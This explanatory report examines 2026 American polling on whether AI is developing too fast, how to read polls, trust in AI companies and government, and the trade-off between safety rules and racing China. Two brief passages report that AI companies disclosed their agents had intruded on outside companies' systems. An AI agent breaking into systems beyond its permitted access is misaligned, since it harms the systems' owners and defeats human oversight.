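# Public distrust of fast AI development and the national-security case for racing China

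## The two positions and the terms of the dispute

In the United States, much of the public disagrees with the federal government about how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down, and he rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Later that month, 64% of American adults told interviewers that AI is developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

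The two statements do not directly contradict each other. Trump was talking about a race with China, where the distance between the rivals is what matters, while the interviewers asked about the speed of AI in the United States. A person could consistently tell them that AI is moving too fast and also want China to stay behind. It therefore helps to distinguish two kinds of survey question. A *pace question* asks whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. A *trade-off question* asks people to weigh safety rules or slower development against a lead over China or other countries. Trump's reply is a short version of the *racing argument*: national security requires the United States to develop AI as fast as it can, because a rival would otherwise take the lead.

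### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be an ordinary one today. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all tasks. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence", in two words, as its name for all AI, including systems such as customer-service chatbots that are not superintelligent in the older sense.

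People who object to the pace of AI development ask for different things. A slowdown means developing AI more slowly, usually so that safety measures can catch up. A pause means stopping for a time. In March 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. A ban would outlaw a kind of system, such as superintelligence, and leave other AI legal. Someone who answers "too fast" to a question about the pace of development shows some sympathy for a slowdown, but not whether they would support a pause or a ban.

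Preemption is federal action that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. Congress can do this by statute because the US Constitution ranks federal law above state law. A president acting alone has weaker tools, such as suing states or attaching conditions to federal money. Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. They matter to the racing argument because the United States can try to keep its lead by developing AI faster or by slowing China down. Someone can therefore favour both slower development at home and tighter controls on what China can buy.

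### Dislike, speed and distrust

Press coverage of Americans' negative views on AI often treats at least three attitudes as one: disliking AI, thinking it is developing too fast, and distrusting the companies and officials in charge of it.

In February 2026, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked the same 5,119 adults about all of these. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) reports that four in ten expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while about two thirds thought it was advancing too quickly. At least a quarter of adults must therefore think AI is advancing too quickly without expecting it to have a negative effect on society.

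Distrust is a separate matter. In the same survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in US companies to develop it responsibly. Many people evidently hold both doubts, which gives them reason to want companies regulated but to expect little from regulation. Confidence in the government also seems to depend on who runs it. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, Democrats became less confident in federal regulation of AI and Republicans became more confident.

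*Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), by the polling company Gallup, found a similar gap between people's views of AI and their trust in the businesses that use it. In the survey, 39% of adults said AI does more harm than good, and only 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use it responsibly. Even if everyone in the 39% distrusts businesses, roughly another third of adults must distrust them while holding a neutral or favourable view of AI itself.

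People who view AI negatively do not always avoid it. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of adults use chatbots. Adults under 30 are especially likely both to use AI and to expect harm from it. People can also be both hopeful and worried about AI, as the title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) indicates.

### How to read a poll

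A poll estimates what a population thinks from the answers of a small part of it, so its accuracy depends heavily on how the pollster finds those people. For a probability-based panel, the pollster recruits people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, and nobody can volunteer. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), the center's methods chief, Courtney Kennedy, explains that Pew picks addresses at random from a list of US homes and writes to them by post. For an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up, for example after seeing an advertisement that offers a reward for taking surveys.

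Some people who sign up for opt-in surveys want only the reward and click through the questions as fast as they can. In a 2022 opt-in survey, 12% of respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. A year later, another opt-in poll made headlines by finding that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center asked its own panel the same question and got 3%, as it reports in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024).

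AI has made this kind of cheating easier. Kennedy calculates that someone with five AI bots could in principle earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, compared with about $22 from Pew's panel, which allows one account per person and sends fewer than two surveys a month. The pollster Gary Langer describes research that found signs of bots in 6% to nearly 20% of responses on several panels, and in 41% on another. Langer's *Opt-in Online Research* (2026) lists many such problems.

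Kennedy says that opt-in polls may come close to probability-based polls when they measure what all adults think about a topic. They have done badly on young adults and on rare opinions or behaviours. An opt-in figure for the public's view of AI therefore deserves some credit, though much less if it covers only people under 30.

The margin of error measures how far a result may stray from the truth simply because the pollster interviewed a sample instead of everyone. ABC News uses the standard formula, in percentage points:

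margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n) × 100

Here n is the number of people in the sample, and the factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if the pollster drew many samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 would give a figure within the margin of the true one. Pollsters then widen the margin to account for the sample's design, including the weights that match it to the population on traits such as age and education.

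For the September poll on AI's speed, which had 2,140 respondents, the formula gives a margin of 2.1 points, but the published margin is 2.9. That puts the 64% result between about 61% and 67%. The actual uncertainty is larger, because the margin doesn't account for people the pollster could not reach, those who declined and those who misunderstood the question. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) reports that several studies found the average total error to be about twice the stated margin. Doubling the margin here gives a range of roughly 58% to 70%, which is still a clear majority.

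For a group of only 100 respondents, the formula gives a margin of almost 10 points before any enlargement, so a modest gap between, say, young Republicans and young Democrats may be due to chance. The calculation has no proper basis for opt-in polls, because their samples aren't drawn at random. Langer cites the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, which calls a margin of sampling error on such a poll "misleading".

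Pollsters also survey different populations, so their results are not strictly comparable. Pew and Gallup interview adults, including noncitizens and citizens who have never registered to vote. Other firms interview only registered voters, as Change Research did for *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, its survey on AI rules and competition with China. Registered voters are closer to the electorate that members of Congress face, though many of them don't vote.

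#### Wording and sponsors

Small changes to a question can produce large changes in the answers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five probability-based polls on AI. Pew asked whether people were more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or in between; 37% chose the middle answer and only 9% were more excited. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% said more good. A writer could therefore cite a sound poll to report that a third of Americans view AI favourably, or that fewer than a tenth do. In all five polls, however, negative answers outnumbered positive ones.

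Offering a "not sure" option can also affect poll results, particularly on a subject that many people rarely think about. Eileen Yam, a researcher at Pew, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that around a fifth of respondents choose it on some AI questions. About as many chose it on Pew's question about pace, but the share who said "too fast" was still close to the 64% in the September poll, where nearly everybody picked one of the three speeds. The "too fast" share therefore does not appear to depend much on the list of answers.

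Mentioning China in a poll question may itself affect the answers. FlowingData's *Survey answers and framing the question* summarises a *New York Times* analysis of tariff polls, which found that fewer than half of respondents favoured tariffs in general, but support was higher in polls that mentioned China. These polls were about tariffs rather than AI, and they differed in more than the mention of China, but the finding is still a reason to read the full text of any trade-off question before relying on the result.

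A March 2026 poll found that AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than leading China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign commissioned the poll, and Jones (2026) notes in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that this coalition includes actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens. A poll's sponsor decides what to ask and often whether to publish the results, and Kennedy (2024) warns in *A Polling Primer* that campaigns release their polls selectively. The finding may be right, but it needs support from pollsters with less at stake.

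A dispute from the same month shows both problems. Blue Rose Research had asked people to choose between helping American workers, even at some cost to technology companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objected that this choice reveals little about which policies people want, and that the stated aim was to find messages that increase support for Democrats. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) has a point about the wording, since few people would pick the second option as written. But ITIF is also selective. It treats an even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) as the public's actual sentiment, and dismisses as science fiction the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful.

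### The main actors

- The White House opposes a slowdown. President Trump accepts that some regulation is needed but in mid-September 2026 gave no specifics.
- Congress has members in both parties who want guardrails, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes it as divided and inactive. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, calls losing the edge over China a national security threat; the leading House Democrat, Hakeem Jeffries, wants to slow the pace of development.
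- State governments pass AI laws of their own, which federal preemption would override.
- AI companies build the frontier models. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both said in September 2026 that they wanted a slower pace.
- Investors pay for the models and the data centres that run them. One of them, David Sacks, also co-chairs a White House advisory council, and replied to the company heads that they could slow down on their own.
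- Safety groups and former industry insiders press for limits. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, has urged the United States and China to slow down together.
- Pollsters supply the evidence about public opinion, chiefly Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac and AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago.
- Beijing governs the companies that are America's main competitors in AI, and follows its own approach to regulating them.

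### Timeline

- November 2021: Pew first asks whether the growing use of AI makes Americans more concerned or more excited. The concerned outnumber the excited by about two to one.
- 7 October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter calling for a six-month pause.
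- 20 January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls on the AI industry to slow down.
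- 13 September 2026: Trump, on a visit to Ireland, rejects the idea.
- 24–28 September 2026: AP-NORC conducts its poll on the speed of AI, and publishes the results on 8 October.
- 3 November 2026: Americans vote in the midterm elections.
- 16 November 2026: Roser publishes the comparison of five national polls on AI.

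## What Americans say about AI's speed, their data and who they trust

Pollsters asked national samples of Americans about the pace of AI at least eight times between January and October 2026. Each time, a majority answered that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five of these polls, in which the majority ranges from 55% to 77%, a gap too wide for sampling error to explain.

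The table shows those five polls, including one by Fox News and one from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also includes the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues at Pew and two YouGov polls for *The Economist*, one from early May (YouGov, 2026) and one from three weeks later. Where the pollster asked what companies should do, the "too fast" column combines the answers "slow down" and "stop".

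| Poll | Sample | Question | Too fast | About right | Democrats, too fast | Republicans, too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence" is too quick, too slow or about right | 59% | 33% | 64% | 54% |
| Pew, in Gottfried and colleagues, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, with "not sure" as an option | 63% | 19% | – | – |
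| The Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | Adults | Whether AI is moving too fast, too slowly or about right | 71% | 27% | 77% | 68% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | Adults | A similar question | 65% | 22% | 71% | 66% |
| CBS News/YouGov, in Hendrix, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 55% | 37% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 77% | 14% | – | – |
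| AP-NORC, in Labow, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is "developing too fast, not developing fast enough" or about right | 64% | 27% | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, in Hendrix, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% | 21% | 82% | 59% |

In none of the eight did more than 8% want AI to move faster.

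### Why the figures differ

Six of the polls asked people to judge the current speed. CBS News and Quinnipiac instead asked what companies should do about it, and they got the lowest and highest figures. Their interviews were about a week apart, so the 22-point difference is probably due mostly to wording rather than events. CBS News offered four speeds and gave no reason for choosing any of them. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems, and its options to slow down or stop applied only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, which gave people both a reason for the delay and an end to it. In the CBS sample, 12% wanted companies to stop, compared with 30% in Quinnipiac's.

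The 55% is therefore the better estimate of support for an unconditional slowdown, and the 77% is the better estimate of support for slowing down until companies have shown that their systems are safe. Neither figure can replace AP-NORC's finding that 64% think AI is developing too fast, because people can hold that view without wanting anyone to slow AI down.

Fox News asked about the *use* of AI, so respondents may have thought more about schools and offices than about laboratories. It also asked the question months before several AI companies disclosed that their agents had intruded on outside systems.

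A "not sure" option can also make opinion appear to shift. The "too fast" share fell from 71% in YouGov's early May poll to 65% three weeks later. But the first poll's results add up to 100% and the second's to only 88%, which implies that about 12% were unsure or gave no answer in the second. Among people who picked a speed, the "too fast" share was 71% in the first poll and 74% in the second, so the drop need not mean that anyone had changed their mind.

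### The parties

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to object to AI's speed in every poll with party figures, and the gap seems to have grown during the year. In YouGov's two spring polls it was nine points and then five. By October it was 23, with Democrats up to 82% and Republicans down to 59%. Part of the change may be because the October poll covered registered voters, who tend to be more partisan than adults in general. But AP-NORC's poll of all adults found a gap of 22 points, compared with 10 in the Fox News poll in January.

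President Trump rejected a slowdown in mid-September, and Democrats made an election issue of the administration's resistance to regulation. Voters often adopt their leaders' positions once the parties disagree in public, so it is unsurprising that the partisan gap widened somewhat. Most Republicans still said "too fast" in both of the later polls.

The exception is the CBS News poll, in which only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. Some Republicans apparently think AI is moving too fast but do not want American companies to slow down, although comparing different samples is weak evidence of what any one person thinks. Holding both views would make sense if they accept the argument for racing China.

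### What people want the government to prioritise

AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also considered economic growth and limiting environmental harm highly important. About half said the same of technological innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competition with China.

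Republicans and Democrats differed little in how they rated human control, workers and innovation. Republicans cared more than Democrats about growth and competition with other countries, and less about the environment.

Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them very important. The ranking suggests that China is not most people's first concern in AI policy, but it does not show what they would choose if safety rules threatened the American lead.

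### How opinion has changed since 2021

Pollsters have asked about AI's pace only occasionally, so the best long-running surveys measure general concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* tracks the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. It was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Nearly all of the increase came soon after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9% over the whole period. The 2021 figures are slightly less certain than the rest because, as Roser notes, Pew's question that year referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition.

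In Gallup's polling, by contrast, the share of adults who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The recent increase mostly reversed the earlier drop.

Quinnipiac asks whether people expect AI to do more harm or good in their day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to the earlier of its reports titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, which suggests that many of the new pessimists had been undecided. By September 2026, the share expecting more harm was 53%, practically unchanged despite a summer of news about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. Worry about the speed of AI development may respond more to events. Pew's October survey of 5,273 adults found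 that it was rising (Park, *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, 2026).

The two parties also moved in opposite directions, which the national average does not show. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while the Republican share fell nine points between 2023 and 2025. By June 2026, the share was 56% among Democrats and 49% among Republicans.

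### Personal data

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and only 3% expected it to become more secure. Another 10% thought AI would make little difference, and 16% were not sure.

Pollsters did not ask what people thought would happen to their information, so respondents may have had in mind criminals stealing it, companies training models on it, or governments using it to watch people. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that about half of adults said AI would make patients' health information less secure, and many were unsure. People are more evenly divided on surveillance. In March, 45% told Quinnipiac that they supported the military's use of AI in surveillance for security purposes, and 44% opposed it. Opposition reached 58% among Generation Z adults (born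 1997 to 2008).

Many Americans use AI despite fearing for their data. About half of adults use chatbots, and enough people expect AI to make personal information less secure that at least a fifth of adults must be in both groups. Some chatbot use is sensitive. Gottfried and colleagues found that a fifth of adults have turned to chatbots for medical advice and a tenth for emotional support. People may use chatbots despite the worry because it is mild, or because they see no practical way to avoid the risk.

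Worry about personal data is much older than chatbots. Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974 out of concern about computerised government files, and the act still governs how federal agencies handle records about individuals. By the end of 2025, Congress had passed no general privacy law for private companies, only statutes for particular kinds of information. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, for example, covers hospitals, most doctors, health insurers and the firms that process records for them. It does not normally cover a company that offers a chatbot to the public, so a symptom that someone types into ChatGPT at home lacks the federal protection it would have if they described it to a doctor.

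The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that breaks its own privacy policy, but the company decides what that policy promises. States have filled part of the gap. Californians can ask a company what data it has about them and tell it to delete that data or not to sell it. By 2025, about 20 states had general privacy laws. These laws typically exempt information that is already public, which limits their use against companies that collect web pages and social media posts to train AI models. Every state also requires companies to notify people of certain data breaches, but the notice comes after the data has been exposed.

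The 71% may therefore be right about their position, at least as a matter of law. Wanting protection also doesn't necessarily make them hostile to AI. In research for a 2025 report, Gallup found that Americans favoured US progress in AI but prioritised rules on safety and data security.

### Trust in government, companies and parties

Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to distrust the government to regulate AI, a reversal since 2024, according to Pew. That year, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In 2026, the shares were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. Both groups include independents who lean towards the party. The change of president cannot fully explain this distrust, since most Republicans lacked confidence under Trump and most Democrats lacked it under Joe Biden.

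Attitudes to companies have also split along party lines. In both years, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, but that share rose six points among Democrats, to 65%, and fell seven points among Republicans, to 53%.

Americans are more negative when asked about the people in charge. In September, 74% of adults told Quinnipiac University that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. Americans trust businesses that use AI only slightly more, and Gallup found that trust in them had fallen from 30% to 20% in one year among adults under 30. Republicans remain the most trusting group in Gallup's data, but their trust also fell, from 41% to 35%.

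Neither party has gained much from public distrust of AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved. But only 23% trusted the Democratic Party more than the Republican Party on the issue, while 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

People who distrust the regulators still want regulation. In March, 74% told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The word "independent" may matter because it lets people favour rules without relying on officials or executives they distrust.

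Americans agree less on who should do the job. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports little consensus among the registered voters Fox News polled in December 2025. Americans may prefer state governments to Washington. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a margin of more than three to one in the states' favour, but Public Citizen is an advocacy group that assembled the memo to argue for stronger rules.

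### Does the distrust come from unfamiliarity?

New technologies often alarm people who have not used them. If unfamiliarity explained the distrust of AI, distrust should shrink as people get to know the technology, and those who know it best should worry least.

Americans' views of AI have not improved, even though more of them now use it and consider themselves knowledgeable about it. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though Pew changed its question slightly in between. According to Gallup, the share who consider themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% over the same two years. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a similar pattern across countries. Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, and called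 this the "Paradox of the Worried West". This comparison alone would prove little, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

Quinnipiac University asked people in its March poll both how much they knew about AI and how they felt about it, which makes the poll the most direct test of whether concern varies with knowledge. Half of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned, compared with 39% of those who knew a good amount, 35% of those who knew some and 31% of those who knew hardly anything. The top group contained only about 200 people and rated its own knowledge, but the 19-point gap between the top and bottom groups is too large to attribute to chance.

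Unfamiliarity with AI seems to explain a lack of enthusiasm for it. Only 12% of people who knew hardly anything about AI were very or somewhat excited about it, compared with 44% of those who knew a great deal. People who know more about AI apparently have stronger feelings about it, both positive and negative.

### Does it come from bad experiences?

Perhaps people distrust AI because they have used it and been disappointed. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 51% said they used AI to research topics they were curious about, but 76% said they could trust information from it only some of the time or hardly ever.

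But people who use AI mostly report that it helps them. Three in ten adults told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. More also said chatbots help than hurt how informed they feel and, less clearly, their creativity. When Fox News asked voters in January what AI had done to their own lives, 53% said it had not made much difference, 26% that it had helped and 20% that it had harmed them. Voters under 30 were more likely to report either effect, with 45% saying AI had helped them and 28% that it had harmed them.

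Adults under 30 are also the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. In Pew's February survey, 48% of them expected it to be negative over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 49 and 37% of those aged 50 and over. Gallup found that 47% of under-30s thought AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024.

Young adults' pessimism does not extend to every question. For years, adults under 30 were less worried than older groups on Pew's measure of concern and excitement, but they now match most of them. They have often been less worried than older people about AI's speed. In early May, 64% of them told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of people aged 65 and over. YouGov's panel is opt-in, which makes its figures for the young doubtful, but Fox News drew its sample at random from a voter file and found a difference in the same direction. Axios'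 *Americans to business* (2025) describes an earlier poll in which 74% of Generation Z and 91% of baby boomers favoured slower AI. AP-NORC's September poll is the exception, with more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The young may have changed their minds over the summer, or the pollsters may have reached different kinds of young people.

Fear for jobs fits this pattern better than unfamiliarity or bad experience, neither of which fits it well. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States rose from 61% to 73% between 2024 and 2026 in Pew's surveys, and from 62% to 75% in one year in Gallup's. In YouGov's early May poll, 74% of people who were very worried about AI replacing jobs that they or their families depend on were pessimistic about its long-term effects on society, compared with 35% of those who were not worried at all.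 General pessimism about AI could explain both answers, so the correlation does not establish that worry about jobs causes the pessimism. It does show how someone can find a chatbot useful and still resent what it may do to the labour market they are about to enter.

Most workers are more worried about the labour market than about their own jobs. In March, 70% of adults told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. YouGov has also found, on many subjects unrelated to AI, that Americans tend to be more hopeful about their own lives than about other people's.

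### Are these opinions shallow?

Officials who want to keep up the pace might reply that most people rarely think about AI, and that "too fast" is a cautious answer to give an interviewer, with no consequences for the respondent.

Americans' worries about AI are probably weaker than some poll answers suggest. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 47% said that AI affects their daily lives only a little or not at all. In September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But in YouGov's poll at the turn of June, only 22% agreed that if anybody builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50% disagreed. Although the YouGov statement is far more extreme, the comparison suggests that many of the 73% are worried about the possibility but do not expect it to happen.

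People also know less about the international side of AI. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey published in July, many adults said they were not sure whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI. Voters split 51% to 49% when Fox News asked them in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulation.

The answers on speed look firmer. If people without an opinion were picking at random, they would choose "too slow" about as often as "too fast", but almost nobody chooses "too slow". In Pew's survey, a clear majority chose "too quickly" even though 16% said they were not sure. People who say they know a great deal about AI, and who are the most likely to have thought about the subject, are the most concerned.

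Respondents also distinguish between uses of AI, which suggests that they feel more than a vague unease. In March, 64% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in education, but for health care, 45% expected more harm and 43% more good. In a spring survey of 1,330 adults reported by the Miami Herald, fewer than two in ten expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, but 57% expected positive effects on medical research.

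People may hold firm opinions on AI's speed without voting on them, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Polls about how fast AI should develop do not measure whether people care more about AI than about inflation or immigration. The signs of how strongly people feel are mixed and differ by party. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans told YouGov that the risks of AI were very serious. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center of the University of Pennsylvania, was struck by how little the parties' supporters differed on AI compared with almost everything else, and said that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". If he is right, either party could win votes by persuading people that it has the right approach. Until one does, politicians risk little by ignoring the majority on AI's speed, except perhaps where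 a proposed data centre has given local voters a more immediate reason to care.

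## What Americans choose when a lead over China is at stake

Most Americans want the United States to lead the world in AI, and most also want safety rules that could slow its development. Gallup asked about both in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works to strengthen American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 79% of adults thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than other countries. They also report that 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", so at least 59% of adults gave both answers.

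People can distrust fast AI development and also accept the national-security case for racing China, until someone makes them choose. When pollsters have done so, the results have ranged from eight in ten favoring caution to a plurality seeing a Chinese lead as a greater danger than rapid development at home. Much of that range comes from differences in the options pollsters offered.

### How much Americans care about leading

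In late June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% said extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important.

RAND, a research organisation that often works on defence, had asked 2,000 Americans a similar question in spring 2025. On a scale from 0 to 10, 37% rated the importance of American leadership at 10, and 72% rated it at 6 or higher. Asked how concerned they would be if China became the world leader, 38% answered 10 and 72% answered 6 or higher.

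Across the three surveys, 72% to 79% of Americans care at least somewhat about leading in AI, and about four in ten care a great deal. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public appears to see winning the race as a top national priority. The ratings cannot establish that, because respondents could give a 10 to American leadership and to everything else they valued. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that when AP-NORC asked about several goals in September 2026, competition with China ranked below human control and jobs.

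Few Americans believe that their country leads China in AI. In Pew's June survey, 36% said China was more advanced and only 12% said the United States was, while 18% called them about equal and 33% were not sure. Gallup found in 2025 that 22% thought the United States was falling behind other countries and 12% thought it was moving ahead. Only 15% were confident that it would have the most advanced AI in ten years, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025).

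This pessimism predates ChatGPT and DeepSeek. In a survey published in 2019, the research organisation GovAI asked people to rate either American or Chinese AI research against that of other industrialised countries. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that 52% of those asked about China rated its research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% of those asked about the United States.

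These beliefs make answers to any question about giving up America's lead harder to interpret. Someone who thinks China is already ahead may feel there is little left to lose, or may feel even more urgency to catch up.

### Safety rules or speed

In 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if that meant weaker rules. Only 9% chose speed, and 11% were unsure. The question did not mention China or any other rival, so respondents who had never connected slower development with a Chinese lead would have had no reason to do so.

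The result is also more than a year old, but support for safety rules has probably not collapsed since then. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 3,152 adults, reports that trust in AI was still low and that optimism about its effects on jobs and the economy had declined.

A Fox News poll in December 2025 asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to developing AI, to manage potential risks to the United States, and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara reported that about eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten chose speed. The poll drew its 1,001 respondents at random from a voter file, so it is good evidence that mentioning China does not by itself make most voters want to race. But as Balara describes the question, voters were not told that being careful would let China get ahead.

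In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would want stricter AI rules even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China, and a majority said yes. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports that Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more of them favoured it than opposed it even on these terms. In a March 2025 survey by the same company, majorities in both parties supported stricter rules that could make American firms less competitive globally. Most voters in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow down China's AI development.

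The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for more cautious AI development, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. It told them that some leaders wanted the government to help American companies innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors, while some officials feared the security risks of releasing advanced models without review. It then asked whether the government should avoid new requirements and focus on "helping American companies develop AI quickly", or more actively review advanced models before release. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 69% chose review and 19% chose speed.

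The review option listed cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to infrastructure as dangers to look for, so a voter who cared only about national security could have chosen it. An earlier poll by the institute, in June 2024, similarly described a "careful controlled approach" as one that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. TIME reported that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred this approach to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

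Another question from the June 2026 poll helps explain these margins. The institute asked whether AI policy should give priority to keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining its strategic advantage, or to giving developers the freedom to innovate. Voters chose strategic advantage by 71% to 17%, almost the same margin by which they had preferred safety review to help for companies. In both cases, they rejected the option that gave companies more freedom. They may care about the race with China but not accept that leaving American companies alone is the way to win it.

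### Slowing down and falling behind

Americans are much more evenly divided when pollsters ask about slowing AI development than when they ask about rules for it. In a September 2026 Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults, 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Many respondents, particularly Trump voters, prioritized keeping a lead over other countries, including China.

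This is the most serious evidence against the idea that Americans will accept a slowdown whatever happens abroad. Respondents had to weigh the possible loss of the US lead over China against the possible end of humanity, and there was still no consensus for slowing down.

Goddard quotes no percentages for the two sides, but the poll also asked about a pause. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 48% of respondents thought AI was now advanced enough that developers should pause. Among 2024 voters, 58% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 44% of Trump's agreed. Some 40% of Trump voters and 28% of Harris voters wanted companies to continue building powerful AI because of its potential benefits.

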